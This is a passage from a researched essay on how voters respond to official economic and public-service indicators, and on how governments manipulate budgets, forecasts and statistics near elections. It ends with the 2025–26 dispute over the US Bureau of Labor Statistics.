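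This evidence is suggestive but limited. The models use at most 16 elections, and the comparison of forecasts uses eight. When Kayser and Leininger fitted the models to all 16 elections at once, the revised figures explained the results slightly better than the first estimates in three of the four models. First estimates could also affect votes other than through newspapers, for example by making businesses more cautious about hiring. And revisions sometimes reflect a new definition of output, which would make the later figures a worse guide to what people experienced at the time.

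Kayser and Leininger (2015) suggest in a shorter account of their work that the media's picture of the economy lost Bush the election, but their own estimates make this doubtful. Two of the models use growth between the first and second quarters. When they are fitted to first estimates, each point of growth adds about 0.5 points of the vote in one model and 0.7 in the other. At those rates, an extra 3.5 points of reported growth would have added between 1.8 and 2.4 points to Bush's vote, and he needed about 3.5 to draw level with Bill Clinton. The calculation could be too low, because it holds the president's popularity constant and better economic news might have raised that too.

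These results are stronger evidence that voters reward the indicator than they first appear, because a first estimate is itself an official figure. Voters who respond more to it than to the revised figure are putting the indicator ahead of the outcome. A leader would therefore gain more from a good first estimate in October than from good growth that statisticians discover five years later, and so has an obvious incentive to pressure the agencies that produce the estimates. The design can't separate the effect of the first estimate from that of its news coverage, since voters encounter the two together.

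### Round numbers in unemployment reports

Garz and Martin did the reverse, comparing cases in which the indicator was almost the same but the coverage differed. The US government publishes an unemployment rate for each state every month, and journalists find round numbers more newsworthy. Suppose the rate rises from 4.6% to 5.0% in one state and from 4.5% to 4.9% in another. Their economies are almost alike, but the state that reaches 5% gets more stories about unemployment. Garz and Martin call such a crossing a "milestone", a bad one if unemployment is rising and a good one if it is falling. They counted a crossing only if the state had not reached that threshold in the previous six months.

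*How Journalists' Preference for Round Numbers Can Influence Elections* (Kang, 2021) reports that a milestone increased newspaper coverage of unemployment by about 10%. According to the appendix to the study, *Media Influence on Vote Choices*, the increase was about eight times as large in months with an election for governor. Garz and Martin compared governors who had just had a milestone with governors in similar economic conditions who hadn't. A bad milestone in the last report before the election lowered the vote share of a governor standing for re-election by about 10 or 11 percentage points, and a good one raised it by roughly 4 to 6. Without a milestone, the unemployment rate had almost no relation to the vote.

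The direction of this effect is easier to believe than its size. Ten points is a large effect for a tenth of a point of unemployment, and the estimate is very uncertain. In a typical version, the margin of error runs from about 2 points to nearly 20. Only 11 of the 342 elections in the data (3.2%) followed a bad milestone, and the governor was standing in only some of those. When Garz and Martin looked at the vote for the governor's party in all 342 elections, they found no clear effect.

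As expected, milestones announced after an election had no relation to its result, since voters couldn't have known about them. Milestones two or three reports before the election had no clear effect either, so any influence is probably brief. Governors' approval ratings fell by 8 to 10 points after a bad milestone in an election month but didn't move in other months. Candidates' television advertising changed little, which makes it less likely that voters heard about the milestones from campaigns rather than newspapers.

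The checks don't rule out two other explanations. First, voters may give round numbers extra weight, as journalists do. If 6.0% sounds much worse to them than 5.9%, they will react differently to the two figures even if both get the same amount of coverage. Second, every governor who faced a bad milestone while standing for re-election was a Republican. Given Wright's finding about Democrats, extra attention to unemployment may have hurt these governors as Republicans rather than as incumbents, and the data contain no Democratic governor in the same position for comparison.

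If Garz and Martin are broadly right, the published unemployment rate affects votes only if the news covers it. That would make sense if voters care about unemployment but rarely know their own state's rate. The result less clearly applies to national elections, where unemployment gets much more attention in ordinary months and a milestone adds proportionally less to it.

### How much of the effect passes through newspapers

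Kayser and Peress used *mediation analysis* to try to separate the part of the economy's effect on votes that works through the tone of newspapers from the part that does not. They published preliminary results in 2015. *Do Voters Respond to the Economy or to News Reporting* (2026) is a much larger analysis of 3 million articles from 15 countries in six languages.

In the 2015 version, they first measured tone with a program that searched for words about growth, unemployment or inflation and counted the positive and negative words near them, with rules for negations and for words such as "rising". Each newspaper's monthly score for a subject was the share of its passages on that subject that were positive. Where possible, they used one left-wing and one right-wing paper from each country.

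The effect of growth on the vote through newspapers is the product of two estimates. In 2015, a point of growth raised the positive share of growth coverage by 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. A rise in that share from 0 to 1 was associated with 19.75 more points of the vote for the prime minister's party. Multiplying 0.023 by 19.75 gives about 0.45 points of the vote for each point of growth. The remaining effect of growth, usually called the *direct effect*, was close to zero. Each extra point of unemployment, by contrast, directly reduced the government's vote by 0.89 points and had almost no effect through newspaper tone.

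The 2015 estimates came from only 89 elections, and the overall effect of growth in that sample was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With more data, the 2026 study found that about 30% of growth's effect on the vote passes through the tone of newspaper coverage. It again found that unemployment affects the vote directly. The estimated share of growth's effect that passes through the news fell from all of it to less than a third between the two studies, so the 30% is best treated as a rough estimate.

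Another result from 2015 supports the finding on unemployment. Newspaper tone tracked recent changes in unemployment and was almost unrelated to its level, while votes tracked the level more closely than the change. If voters had judged unemployment by the tone of the papers, their votes should have tracked the change more closely too.

The method's main weakness is that newspaper tone is not randomly assigned, so the estimates are right only if no hidden factor affects both tone and votes after accounting for the economic figures. For example, handling a crisis well might win a government both warmer economic reporting and more votes, and the method would count those votes as an effect of the newspapers' tone. The word "direct" can also mislead, because it covers every influence except the tone of the newspapers in the study, including television, conversation, opposition speeches, losing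 one's job and seeing the unemployment rate in a headline. These influences have very different implications for a leader.

The finding on unemployment can be reconciled with Garz and Martin's finding that unemployment news matters a great deal. They studied how *much* newspapers wrote about unemployment, while the mediation analysis measures how *positively* newspapers wrote about it. Voters could learn something important from a neutral report that the rate has reached 6%, without any change in tone. The elections also differ, since voters blame national governments for unemployment and hear about it all the time.

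### How faithfully newspapers report the figures

If newspapers mostly repeat the official figures, voters who follow the news are indirectly following those figures. Kayser and Peress (2021), in *Does the Media Cover the Economy Accurately?*, found that in 16 rich democracies the tone of most mainstream papers tracked the economy well, with very little partisan bias. But the papers covered the economy more when results were bad. A government can therefore expect voters to hear more about unemployment when it rises, and papers may cover it less when the government brings it down.

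The news also has some influence of its own. Boydstun, Highton and Linn (2017) found that the part of American news tone that economic performance couldn't explain still affected people's opinions of the economy. An alternative explanation is that journalists know things that current figures leave out. Soroka, Stecula and Wlezien compared more than 30,000 American newspaper stories with economic data and found that coverage reflects expectations about the future more than present conditions. *A Cross-National Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Economic News* found that news tone and public opinion both predict economic change in the United States, Britain and Canada. Some of the news's apparently independent influence may therefore come from early reporting of changes that later appear in the figures.

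Accurate reporting of an indicator can still mislead voters about their own interests. Jacobs, Matthews and colleagues (2020) found in *Whose News* that the tone of economic news follows the fortunes of the rich. They attribute this to newspapers reporting totals such as economic growth, which often goes disproportionately to people at the top, rather than to journalists' sympathies. Suppose the richest tenth receive 40% of all income and gain 6% in a year, while everyone else gains 0.5%. Total income rises by 2.7%, and a newspaper can truthfully report a good year, though nine people in ten barely noticed it. Voters who reward the government for that growth are rewarding a proxy for their own interests.

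Votes give leaders a reason to move these indicators, but leaders must also be able to move them. Garz and Martin's round numbers allow a small test of whether governors can. A governor who expects to lose ten points at 6.0% unemployment should try very hard to face the voters at 5.9%, so bad milestones should be rarer just before elections if governors can prevent them. They were as common then as at other times. Good milestones were about two percentage points more common in election months, but that difference could easily be chance. Governors have few ways to shift a state's unemployment rate by a tenth of a point in a given month, and they don't control the federal agency that produces the figures.

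## Whether voters reward school results, crime figures and service ratings

Retrospective voting should work better for local services than for unemployment, which governors can hardly control. American school boards are responsible for little besides schools, most of their members run without party labels, and schools publish test results every year. School board elections are therefore a good place to check whether voters reward measured results in public services.

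### Test scores and school boards

In *Accountability and Local Elections* (2007), Berry and Howell studied 499 school board races in South Carolina in 2000, 2002 and 2004. In 1999, the state had introduced a standard test for pupils in grades three to eight. Berry and Howell compared each incumbent's vote at each polling place with the latest yearly change in scores at the nearest schools.

In 2000, school board incumbents did better in neighbourhoods where school scores had improved. An incumbent's vote share was about 2.6 percentage points higher in a neighbourhood where scores rose by 3.8 percentile points (roughly a good year) than in one where they fell by 4 (roughly a bad year). Berry and Howell round this difference up to three points, but the margin of error is wide, running from just below zero to about 5.5. Scores for the whole district had no clear relation to the vote, even though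 the board governs the whole district. Voters may have been judging their local school by what they saw of it, rather than by published scores that happened to match their impressions.

Candidates' behaviour in 2000 also suggests that direct impressions mattered. An incumbent had a 62% chance of facing a challenger where the district's scores had fallen, against 44% where they had risen. But most candidates had to decide by mid-September whether to stand, and the state did not release that year's scores until late October. Unless someone leaked the results, the challengers were reacting to what they had seen and heard of the schools.

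Berry and Howell found no sign that test scores affected votes, retirements or challenges in the 2002 and 2004 board elections. They think the most likely reason is a change in news coverage. In 2000, when the testing system was new, 45% of newspaper articles about the board elections discussed test scores. The share fell to 30% in 2002 and 34% in 2004, and reporters wrote more about scoring errors and security breaches. That decline is modest for an effect that disappeared completely, and other things also changed. For example, teachers may have learned to teach to the test, which would have weakened the link between the scores and what parents saw at home.

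Education was also an unusually prominent issue nationwide in 2000. According to Chalkbeat, an education news site, some polls that year ranked it as voters' top issue, and nearly a third of presidential campaign advertisements were about it. By July 2026, after an unprecedented fall in American test scores, only 2% of Americans called education the country's most pressing problem. Journalists had covered the fall heavily, so coverage alone does not make voters care. In one poll, parents ranked test scores last among several ways of judging their children's success.

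The largest study of school board elections finds that voters reward results only a little. Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz collected more than 50,000 races in 16 states. Nearly half were uncontested, and incumbents who ran again won more than 80% of the time. Peetz Stephens (2025) reports in *Few School Board Races Are Competitive. Here's Why* that incumbents' re-election rate varied by less than two percentage points with how much pupils learned. The pattern was much the same whether or not an area had strong local media, which counts against Berry and Howell's explanation. The two findings can both be right, however, because an area can have a local newspaper that isn't writing about test scores that month.

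An average over 16 states could also hide elections in which school results do matter. Brookings' *Test scores and school boards* reports that California school board members did better in elections when student achievement rose, but only in high-turnout years, when ordinary voters take part. In other years, teachers' unions and other organized groups with different priorities make up more of the electorate. South Carolina does not fit this pattern well, because test scores mattered there in 2000 but not in 2004, and both were presidential election years.

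Voters may also reward results for some children but not others. A study led by the political scientist Patrick Flavin, as described by Madison365, found little evidence that the achievement of Black or Hispanic pupils affected school board members' chances of re-election. If so, members who wanted only to keep their seats would have little reason to raise the district's average by helping those pupils.

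### A failing grade and a local tax

Voters in Ohio reacted much more clearly to an official rating of their schools. The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required districts to make "adequate yearly progress" towards having every pupil proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014. Despite the name, the rating depended on how many pupils reached a fixed standard and took little account of how much they had learned during the year. Ohio printed it on annual report cards. Districts there also have to ask voters to approve local school taxes, so a voter who dislikes the rating can vote against the tax.

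Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz (2015), in *No Child Left Behind's school performance metrics may be punishing disadvantaged school districts and students*, examined every such vote from 2003 to 2012. A district with a failing grade was about 10% less likely to get its tax approved. The same district also won approval more easily in years when it had a passing grade than in years when it had a failing one. In many cases the grade had changed only because officials had altered how they calculated it, which is close to a natural experiment. Voters were therefore responding to the grade rather than the test scores behind it.

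The grade was a poor measure of teaching. Pupils from low-income families start school well behind, so their schools could teach them a great deal in a year and still get a failing grade. Seventy per cent of Ohio's "failing" districts were average or better in how much their pupils learned. Voters in those districts withheld money from schools that were doing reasonably well on the outcome most voters presumably cared about.

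In *Do School Report Cards Produce Accountability Through the Ballot Box?* (2016), Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz found little evidence that poor state or federal ratings in Ohio reduced school board members' vote share, increased board turnover or shortened superintendents' tenure. Board members who cared only about re-election could therefore mostly ignore the ratings. The Ohio evidence better supports a financial reason to optimize them than an electoral one, because members who needed a new tax could not ignore them.

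A bad grade can also change who votes. Sparks (2015), in *Educational Accountability*, describes John Holbein's research on North Carolina, where a failing grade for local schools raised turnout at the next school board election by at least five percentage points. Most of the extra voters were affluent people who had said they were likely to vote anyway. Schools with many poor pupils received failing grades most often, so the added turnout came mostly from people with less at stake.

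### Murder and the mayor's approval

Homicide is a good test of whether voters follow crime, because police find it hard to misrecord and newspapers cover it heavily. In *Holding Mayors Accountable*, Arnold and Carnes gathered 150 surveys of how New Yorkers rated their mayors between 1984 and 2009. Monthly homicide incidents climbed to 214 in August 1991 and then fell to about 35. They compared each month's change in approval with the change in homicides two months earlier, to give people time to notice.

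Twenty more homicides in a month lowered the mayor's approval by a little under half a point. At that rate, the entire fall in monthly homicides from 214 to 35 would have raised approval by about 3.6 points. An estimate from the years with the best survey data gives 5.4 points. Mayors also lost an average of 0.4 to 0.5 points for each month in office, which would have cancelled that gain in about a year. Other factors changed approval far more. Michael Bloomberg's rating rose by 52 points between November 2003 and November 2005 without a comparable change in crime.

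The effect is small but fairly believable. Black and white New Yorkers often disagreed sharply about a mayor, yet their ratings rose and fell together, and Arnold and Carnes found no clear difference in how the two groups reacted to crime. But the data are thin, because pollsters asked the question in fewer than half the months and the researchers filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between surveys. The study also can't separate the effect of the homicide count from that of the stories about each killing, since the two moved together.

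Arnold and Carnes found that approval and voting were closely related in New York, but de Benedictis-Kessner (2025) finds a weaker link in surveys of several cities, reported in *Why We Can’t Have Nice Things (in American Cities)*, a draft book on local elections. People who thought well of local services approved more of their local leaders but were no more likely to vote for them, unless they knew a lot about politics. The book opens with Jim Suttle, the mayor of Omaha, who lost his 2013 re-election bid by 57% to 42% even though crime was down, wages had risen 4% in a year and school test scores were rising.

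Governments get so little credit for falling crime partly because many people do not believe it is falling. In most years since the early 1990s, a majority of Americans have told the polling firm Gallup that there was more crime in the country than a year earlier, although recorded crime fell in most of those years. People are usually less pessimistic about crime in their own area, where they have some direct experience. For the country as a whole, they depend on the news and on politicians, as British voters do when they hear that the country is "lawless".

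Voters' beliefs about crime, like their beliefs about inflation, can depend on what they think of the incumbent, which is why Arnold and Carnes used homicide counts instead of survey answers. A mayor may win more votes by persuading people that burglary has fallen than by actually reducing it.

### Council ratings and how people read them

From 2002 the Audit Commission, an independent inspectorate, graded English councils on a five-step scale, from "poor" to "excellent", that was meant to be easier for voters to use than a table of statistics. The political scientists Oliver James and Peter John, and later George Boyne and colleagues, compared the grades with council election results and found that a poor rating hurt the governing party more than a good rating helped it.

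This asymmetry gives councils an incentive to clear a threshold rather than maximize their rating. A council near the bottom has a strong electoral reason to get out of the lowest grade. Once it has done so, its leaders gain little by becoming excellent, and they might do better to spend the effort on something else that voters notice.

Experiments on how people interpret performance figures offer a partial explanation. *Behavioral public performance*, by James, Moynihan and colleagues, reports that citizens tend to doubt good results when the government announces them, and trust independent sources more. Distrust can't fully explain the pattern in England, because an outside inspectorate awarded the grades. Voters may pay more attention to failure, just as newspapers write more about a bad economy than a good one.

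The same research suggests that people's reactions to a figure depend heavily on how it is presented. People feel less safe when told of 4,000 violent crimes per million inhabitants than when told of 0.004 per inhabitant, though the rates are identical, because they notice the 4,000 and neglect what it is divided by. They also interpret figures to fit their politics. Conservatives tended to see worse performance than liberals did in data on President Obama's health insurance law. When the researchers prompted people to think about their own healthcare needs instead of politics, the two sides agreed more about what the data meant.

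People say they want numbers and regard them as more objective than anecdotes. But when James and colleagues gave participants both health statistics and individual patients' stories, the participants found the stories more compelling and remembered them better. A minister who cites a good waiting-time figure is therefore at a disadvantage against an opponent who describes one patient waiting on a trolley all night.

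### Handing voters the information

The studies so far mostly observe voters who may not have seen the figure, but an experiment can make sure that they see it. In the first project of the Metaketa Initiative, seven research teams agreed to run similar trials in developing countries and to publish the results whatever they were, which guards against publication bias. They completed six trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results.

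In the two months before an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters accurate, non-partisan information about how their politicians had performed compared with others. The information came by leaflet, text message or video. In most trials, researchers first asked voters what they believed, so they could tell whether the information was good or bad news to each person. In Benin, for example, a voter might think that the local member took part in parliamentary sessions much more than other members did, and then learn that the member took part a little less than they did.

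There was a lot to learn. Across the six trials, what voters believed about performance had almost no relation to the measured performance (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Yet learning the truth barely changed how they voted:

| Information received | Average change in votes for the incumbent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | +0.62 points | −1.95 to +3.19 |
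| Worse than expected | +0.36 points | −2.80 to +3.51 |

Bad news should have had a negative effect on vote choice. The result hardly depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Fewer than 1% of the 18,886 variations they tried showed a clear effect of either good or bad news on vote choice.

Dunning and colleagues concluded that the information failed to change votes because, on average, it did not change what people thought of the politician's honesty or effort. In some places, many voters also had trouble understanding it. Whether voters found the source credible made no detectable difference.

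These results are strong evidence that a leaflet of facts will not make voters hold politicians to account, but weaker evidence about official indicators. Only the Burkina Faso trial was about the quality of public services. The others covered topics such as attendance in parliament, irregular spending and candidates' policy positions. The intervals also include effects of about three points in the expected direction, as large as the effect of test scores in South Carolina in 2000. And a leaflet delivered privately lacks much of what makes an official rating influential, because the recipient has no reason to think that the neighbours, the newspaper or the opposition have seen the same information.

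Three of the teams tested whether information works better when people know that others have it, by also presenting it at public gatherings. Good news presented this way raised the incumbent's vote substantially, though one trial produced most of the effect, and bad news still had no clear effect. In Mexico, researchers delivered leaflets to most households in the chosen precincts. Official returns showed that incumbents gained votes there, but gained less where the leaflets reported more misuse of money. Both results fit the idea that shared information works better, but neither is strong enough to confirm it.

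### When a service figure reaches the ballot

Publicity seems to matter most in the last few weeks before an election. In Ohio, Kogan and colleagues found that the federal grade had much more effect on tax votes in November, soon after the report cards came out, than on votes later in the year. After twelve months voters appeared to ignore it. South Carolina's scores seemed to affect votes in 2000, when they came out in late October, but not in 2002, when they came out in early October, or in 2004, when they came out in early September. Berry and Howell also cite a study of Israeli mayors, which found that voters punished poor finances in only one of three elections, when information was unusually plentiful. A government that chooses its own release dates can decide which figures come out just before people vote.

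Voters must also know whom to blame. De Benedictis-Kessner compared American cities with one police agency to cities with several. Memphis, for instance, had seven in 2019, including university forces and a regional task force. In cities with one agency, mayors lost about 2.9 points of the vote for each extra crime per 100 residents in the election year, while in cities with several, they lost no votes when crime rose. Each estimate rests on more than a thousand mayoral elections. Cities with several agencies probably differ in other ways, such as having a large university, so the number of agencies may not be the cause. For city councillors, whose part in policing is less obvious, there was no clear effect in either kind of city.

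His results for schools support the same conclusion, but with far less data. In 65 elections in school districts that covered a single city, board members gained about 2.2 points of the vote for each extra percentage point of pupils who were proficient. An experiment on public transport in the Boston area gives more direct support. The quality of the service affected people's opinion of their local government only after researchers told them what it was responsible for. Mani and Mukand's model predicts this pattern.

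A simple grade reaches more voters than a table of scores, but it can misrepresent a school's results. After 2000, South Carolina's reports to parents put each school into one of five categories, and 80% of schools were rated average or better, which gave voters little to act on. New York City had the same problem in 2009, when 97% of its schools had an A or a B. The city raised its standards the next year, and some schools got lower grades. Kogan and colleagues note that parents at those schools became markedly less satisfied, although their pupils' achievement had risen. In Florida, donations to schools fell after a change in the rating system lowered their grades, although pupils' achievement had not declined. An official who makes a lenient grade more accurate can therefore expect to lose support for it, even in a year when the schools improve.

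## What leaders do to budgets, forecasts and official statistics

Suppose a government faces an election in a year and the economy is growing by only 1%. It could try to raise growth. It could cut taxes or spend more, which voters will notice whether or not the economy speeds up. Or it could improve the reported figures by publishing an optimistic forecast, reclassifying some spending or putting pressure on the statisticians. Any of these might win votes, but only higher growth would give voters the outcome they presumably want.

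The tests of Nordhaus's model suggest that leaders rarely manage to time higher growth for an election. They control taxes and spending much more directly.

### Deficits in election years

A *political budget cycle* is a pattern in which governments spend more or tax less when an election is near. Brender and Drazen (2005), in *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies*, looked for this pattern in 68 democracies between 1960 and 2001. They compared each central government's budget balance (revenue minus spending) in election years and other years, controlling for the state of the economy, the age of the population and the previous year's balance. They then separated countries that had held competitive elections throughout the period from those that began holding them during it. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

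| Democracies | Countries | Change in balance in an election year (% of GDP) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68 | −0.35 | −0.59 to −0.11 |
| New | 36 | −0.87 | −1.40 to −0.33 |
| New, without former communist countries | 26 | −0.68 | −1.25 to −0.12 |
| Established | 32 | −0.11 | −0.37 to +0.16 |

New democracies account for the electoral budget cycle in the full sample. Their budget balance worsened by nearly 0.9% of GDP in election years, mostly because spending rose. Established democracies showed no clear change, although the confidence interval includes a deterioration of about a third of a percent of GDP.

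Brender and Drazen think voters in new democracies are easier to impress with pre-election giveaways. These voters have little experience of elections, and their countries may not yet have institutions that publish good budget data or journalists who can interpret it. Voters in established democracies can recognize a giveaway and punish the government for it.

Brender and Drazen's later work supports only half of this explanation. In *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, they studied 74 countries and found that election-year deficits reduced the chance of re-election in developed countries, especially the older democracies. They found no evidence that deficits helped incumbents anywhere, including in new democracies. Leaders in new democracies may be wrong about what wins votes, or the leaders most likely to lose may spend the most, which would hide any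 benefit.

Streb, Lema and Torrens (2005) argue instead, in *Discretional Political Budget Cycles and Separation of Powers*, that cycles are weaker in established democracies because a legislature that the executive does not control can block a giveaway. Older democracies tend to have both experienced voters and stronger legislatures, so the two explanations are hard to separate. They have different implications, though, because if legislatures prevent the cycle, it could return in an old democracy whenever one party controls both branches.

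### Pooling the budget studies

Researchers have looked for budget cycles in hundreds of papers, with conflicting results. In a 2016 meta-analysis, the political scientist Andrew Philips pooled 1,198 estimates from 88 studies. The studies measured budgets in different units, so Philips converted each result to a *partial correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely elections and budgets move together after allowing for other influences. The average was about −0.11 for the budget balance, 0.05 for spending and −0.05 for revenue. By the usual convention, anything below 0.10 in size is small. Philips found publication bias, but he still found a cycle after correcting for it.

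Philips found that total spending rose before elections, and that grants from central to local governments rose most clearly, but found no clear effect on building projects, education or health. This fits poorly with theories in which leaders favour spending that voters can see. However, different governments may favour different visible items, in which case an average across countries would hide the pattern.

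Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, were more sceptical. Across 1,037 regressions in 46 studies, they found "little, if any, systematic evidence" that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results showing such manipulation, although this bias had declined over 25 years.

Yet three years earlier the same two economists had concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets, only less than scholars suggest. That working paper, Cazals and Mandon (2016), in *Political Budget Cycles*, used 1,331 estimates from 57 studies. To correct for publication bias, which inflates imprecise estimates the most because they must be large to count as statistically significant, it fitted a line through the results:

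reported effect = true effect + bias × standard error

The working paper estimated the true effect at 0.021 to 0.033 and the bias at 0.64 to 0.92. With a true effect of 0.03 and a bias of 0.8, a study with a standard error of 0.10 would report an effect of 0.11 on average, nearly four times the true effect. A more precise study, with a standard error of 0.02, would report about 0.05.

A true effect of 0.033 means that elections account for about a tenth of 1% of the variation in budgets that other factors leave unexplained. With so many estimates, even an effect this small can be statistically significant, and the working paper emphasized that it was. It also argued that even slight evidence of manipulation deserves attention because leaders try to hide it. The 2019 version used eleven fewer studies, which could easily make such a small effect statistically insignificant. The two versions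 therefore probably differ less on the size of the cycle than on how to describe it.

Philips's results differ from those of the 2019 paper partly because the two reviews covered different kinds of studies. Philips included studies of single countries and of local elections, and found stronger spending cycles at state and provincial level. Mandon and Cazals focused on national leaders, and their working paper included only studies that compared countries. Philips also tested for publication bias mainly by checking whether results depended on the journal's standing, which is a weaker check on selective reporting than comparing precise and imprecise estimates. For national governments in established democracies, the evidence best supports a budget cycle that is very small or absent.

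### Hiring police before an election

City governments control some services that residents can see, such as policing. In 1997 the economist Steven Levitt reported that large American cities enlarged their police forces mainly in years with an election for mayor or governor. His main question was whether police reduce crime, so he used elections as an instrumental variable for the number of officers. The results suggested that extra police substantially reduced violent crime.

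In 2002 the economist Justin McCrary showed that Levitt's calculations had given the wrong weights to different crimes. With the right weights, the estimate was too imprecise to support Levitt's conclusion that the extra officers reduced crime. The mistake did not affect Levitt's finding that cities hire more officers in election years, which is still decent evidence that local leaders time police hiring around elections.

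### Optimistic forecasts

Governments publish forecasts of economic growth, and voters may take a good forecast as a sign that the government's policies are working. *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Cipullo and Reslow, 2022) compares official forecasts in the United States, Britain and Sweden with forecasts of the same figure that other institutions made at the same time.

Suppose that just before an election the finance ministry forecasts growth of 2.6% and other forecasters predict 2.3%. After the election, the gap falls from 0.3 percentage points to 0.1. If the gap does not shrink over the same months in years without an election, the estimated election bias is 0.2 points. This comparison accounts for economic shocks, which affect all forecasters, and for ministries that are always slightly too optimistic.

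Cipullo and Reslow found that governments overestimated near-term growth by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points before elections. Which year's growth they overestimated depended on when the election was held. American elections come in November, when much of the year's growth has already happened, and the bias appeared in forecasts for the following year. British elections in the sample were in spring, and the bias appeared in forecasts for the election year. In Sweden, which votes in September, it appeared in forecasts for both years.

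In the United States, the bias was larger when the president could run again, when the president's party controlled both houses of Congress, and when the election looked close. Honest optimism should not depend much on whether a president has reached the term limit, so this pattern suggests an electoral motive. However, Cipullo and Reslow are cautious about intent because they can't tell from their data whether a government altered its internal forecast before publication or became overconfident during the campaign.

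In 2010 a new British government moved official forecasting from the Treasury to an independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility, largely to stop political interference. Forecasts became more accurate overall, but the bias before elections remained, which complicates the electoral explanation. Ministers may still have influenced the forecasts indirectly, or some of the bias may never have been deliberate. Britain has held few elections since the reform, so this result is less certain than the others. In Sweden, only the Ministry of Finance published biased forecasts before elections, so voters could find better ones from other public agencies.

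The electoral gain from this is probably tiny. Kayser and Peress found that a point of actual growth was worth about 0.7 points of the vote. Even if voters treated forecast growth as actual growth, an extra 0.3 points would be worth only about 0.2 points of the vote.

### Keeping a deficit out of the accounts

European Union rules that took effect in 1998 limit government deficits to 3% of GDP and government debt to 60%. *It Isn't Just about Greece* (Alt, Lassen and Wehner, 2014) studies how governments made their deficits look smaller without taxing more or spending less.

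Suppose a state railway loses €1 billion and the government borrows the money to cover the loss. If the government records the payment as a subsidy, the deficit rises by €1 billion. If it records the payment as a purchase of shares in the railway, the deficit doesn't change, because the shares count as an asset. In 2002, an election year, Portugal refused to give Eurostat, the European statistical agency, information about roughly €7.4 billion it had paid to seven public enterprises, including the Lisbon metro. Governments can also delay recording goods that suppliers have already delivered. A 2004 audit found that Greece had under-recorded its military spending for several years.

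These devices hide the deficit better than they hide the debt, because the government still has to borrow the money. Alt and colleagues therefore looked at the *stock-flow adjustment*, the part of the rise in debt that the reported deficit doesn't explain. If debt grows by €4 billion in a year with a reported deficit of €2 billion, the adjustment is €2 billion. Some of it can have legitimate causes, such as the government buying genuine financial assets or exchange rates raising the value of foreign debt. But adjustments with legitimate causes should not follow the electoral calendar.

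Across 14 EU countries between 1990 and 2007, the adjustment grew as elections approached where budgets were hard for outsiders to scrutinize, with little or no cycle in more transparent countries. In a country as opaque as Greece, each year closer to the election added about 1% of GDP. With Greece excluded from the data, the figure for Italy and Portugal, the next least transparent, was about 0.5%, or about €750 million for Portugal and €6.9 billion for Italy in 2002.

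Share purchases and delayed recording together accounted for almost all of the pattern, which makes an innocent explanation less likely, although Eurostat reported such detail for only six countries. The new rules also increased the adjustment in countries with opaque budgets, as Goodhart's law would predict, because the deficit had become a target. Still, these countries may differ from the others in ways that also encourage creative accounting, such as having weaker auditors or more powerful finance ministers.

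These findings cast some doubt on the comforting result for established democracies. Brender and Drazen measured reported deficits, which would not include an election-year giveaway that the government books as a share purchase. Some older democracies may have had a budget cycle that did not show in their accounts.

### Growth figures and the view from space

A government that controls its statistical office might change the growth figure itself. To detect this, researchers need a measure of the economy that the government cannot edit. The economist Luis Martínez used satellite measurements of artificial light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows. If the same increase in light comes with more reported growth in dictatorships than in democracies, the dictatorships are probably exaggerating.

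Cipullo and Reslow cite Martínez's estimate that dictatorships overstate growth by 35%. A dictatorship whose economy grew by 2% would therefore report 2.7%. The method compares reported growth with changes in night-time light and uses democracies as the standard, so it can't detect exaggeration common to both kinds of government. It could also mislead if growth in dictatorships produces less light for another reason, such as a different mix of industries. Still, the large gap suggests that courts, opposition parties and a free press do a good deal to protect official figures from exaggeration.

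### The dismissal of the American statistics chief

A recent dismissal in the United States tested those protections. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported unexpectedly weak hiring for July and sharply cut its estimates for the previous two months. President Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, he said he believed the numbers were "rigged".

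Trump offered no evidence for the accusation, Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. He first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republican senators objected. A career official ran the bureau until August 7, 2026, when the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47. A former commissioner welcomed the choice because Matsumoto, who joined the bureau in 2015, had no history of political publications.

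There is no evidence that anyone altered the figures to please the president. After McEntarfer was dismissed, the bureau reported job losses in several months. Hours before Matsumoto was confirmed, it published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

The jobs reports around the November 2026 midterm elections also count against manipulation in the president's favour, because the good news came after the vote and officials trying to help him would have wanted it out before. The last report before the election put September's gain at only 29,000 jobs. Three days after Republicans lost both houses of Congress, the bureau raised that figure to 60,000 and reported 165,000 new jobs for October, more than twice what analysts had forecast (Cameron, 2026, *Trump gets major jobs report boost after midterms rattle markets*).

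In late November, Sky News Arabia's *Trump Opens a New Front With His Administration* (2026, in Arabic) reported that Trump had accused his own administration of deliberately falsifying economic data before the midterms. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Renews War on Federal Data With Rant on ‘Fake Economic Numbers’* (2026) reported that he also wanted an investigation into the growth figures. On December 4, the Bureau of Labor Statistics removed 78,000 jobs from its September and October estimates, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Those estimates had made the economy look too strong, whereas earlier errors had made it look too weak. Errors in both directions look much more like ordinary statistical noise than deliberate falsification.

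The December release also shows that the same figure can be accurately described in different ways. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) described November employment as "essentially unchanged", with 6,000 fewer jobs, while the PBS headline said that employers had cut 6,000 jobs. Neither led with the unemployment rate, which had fallen from 4.5% to 4.0% in a year.

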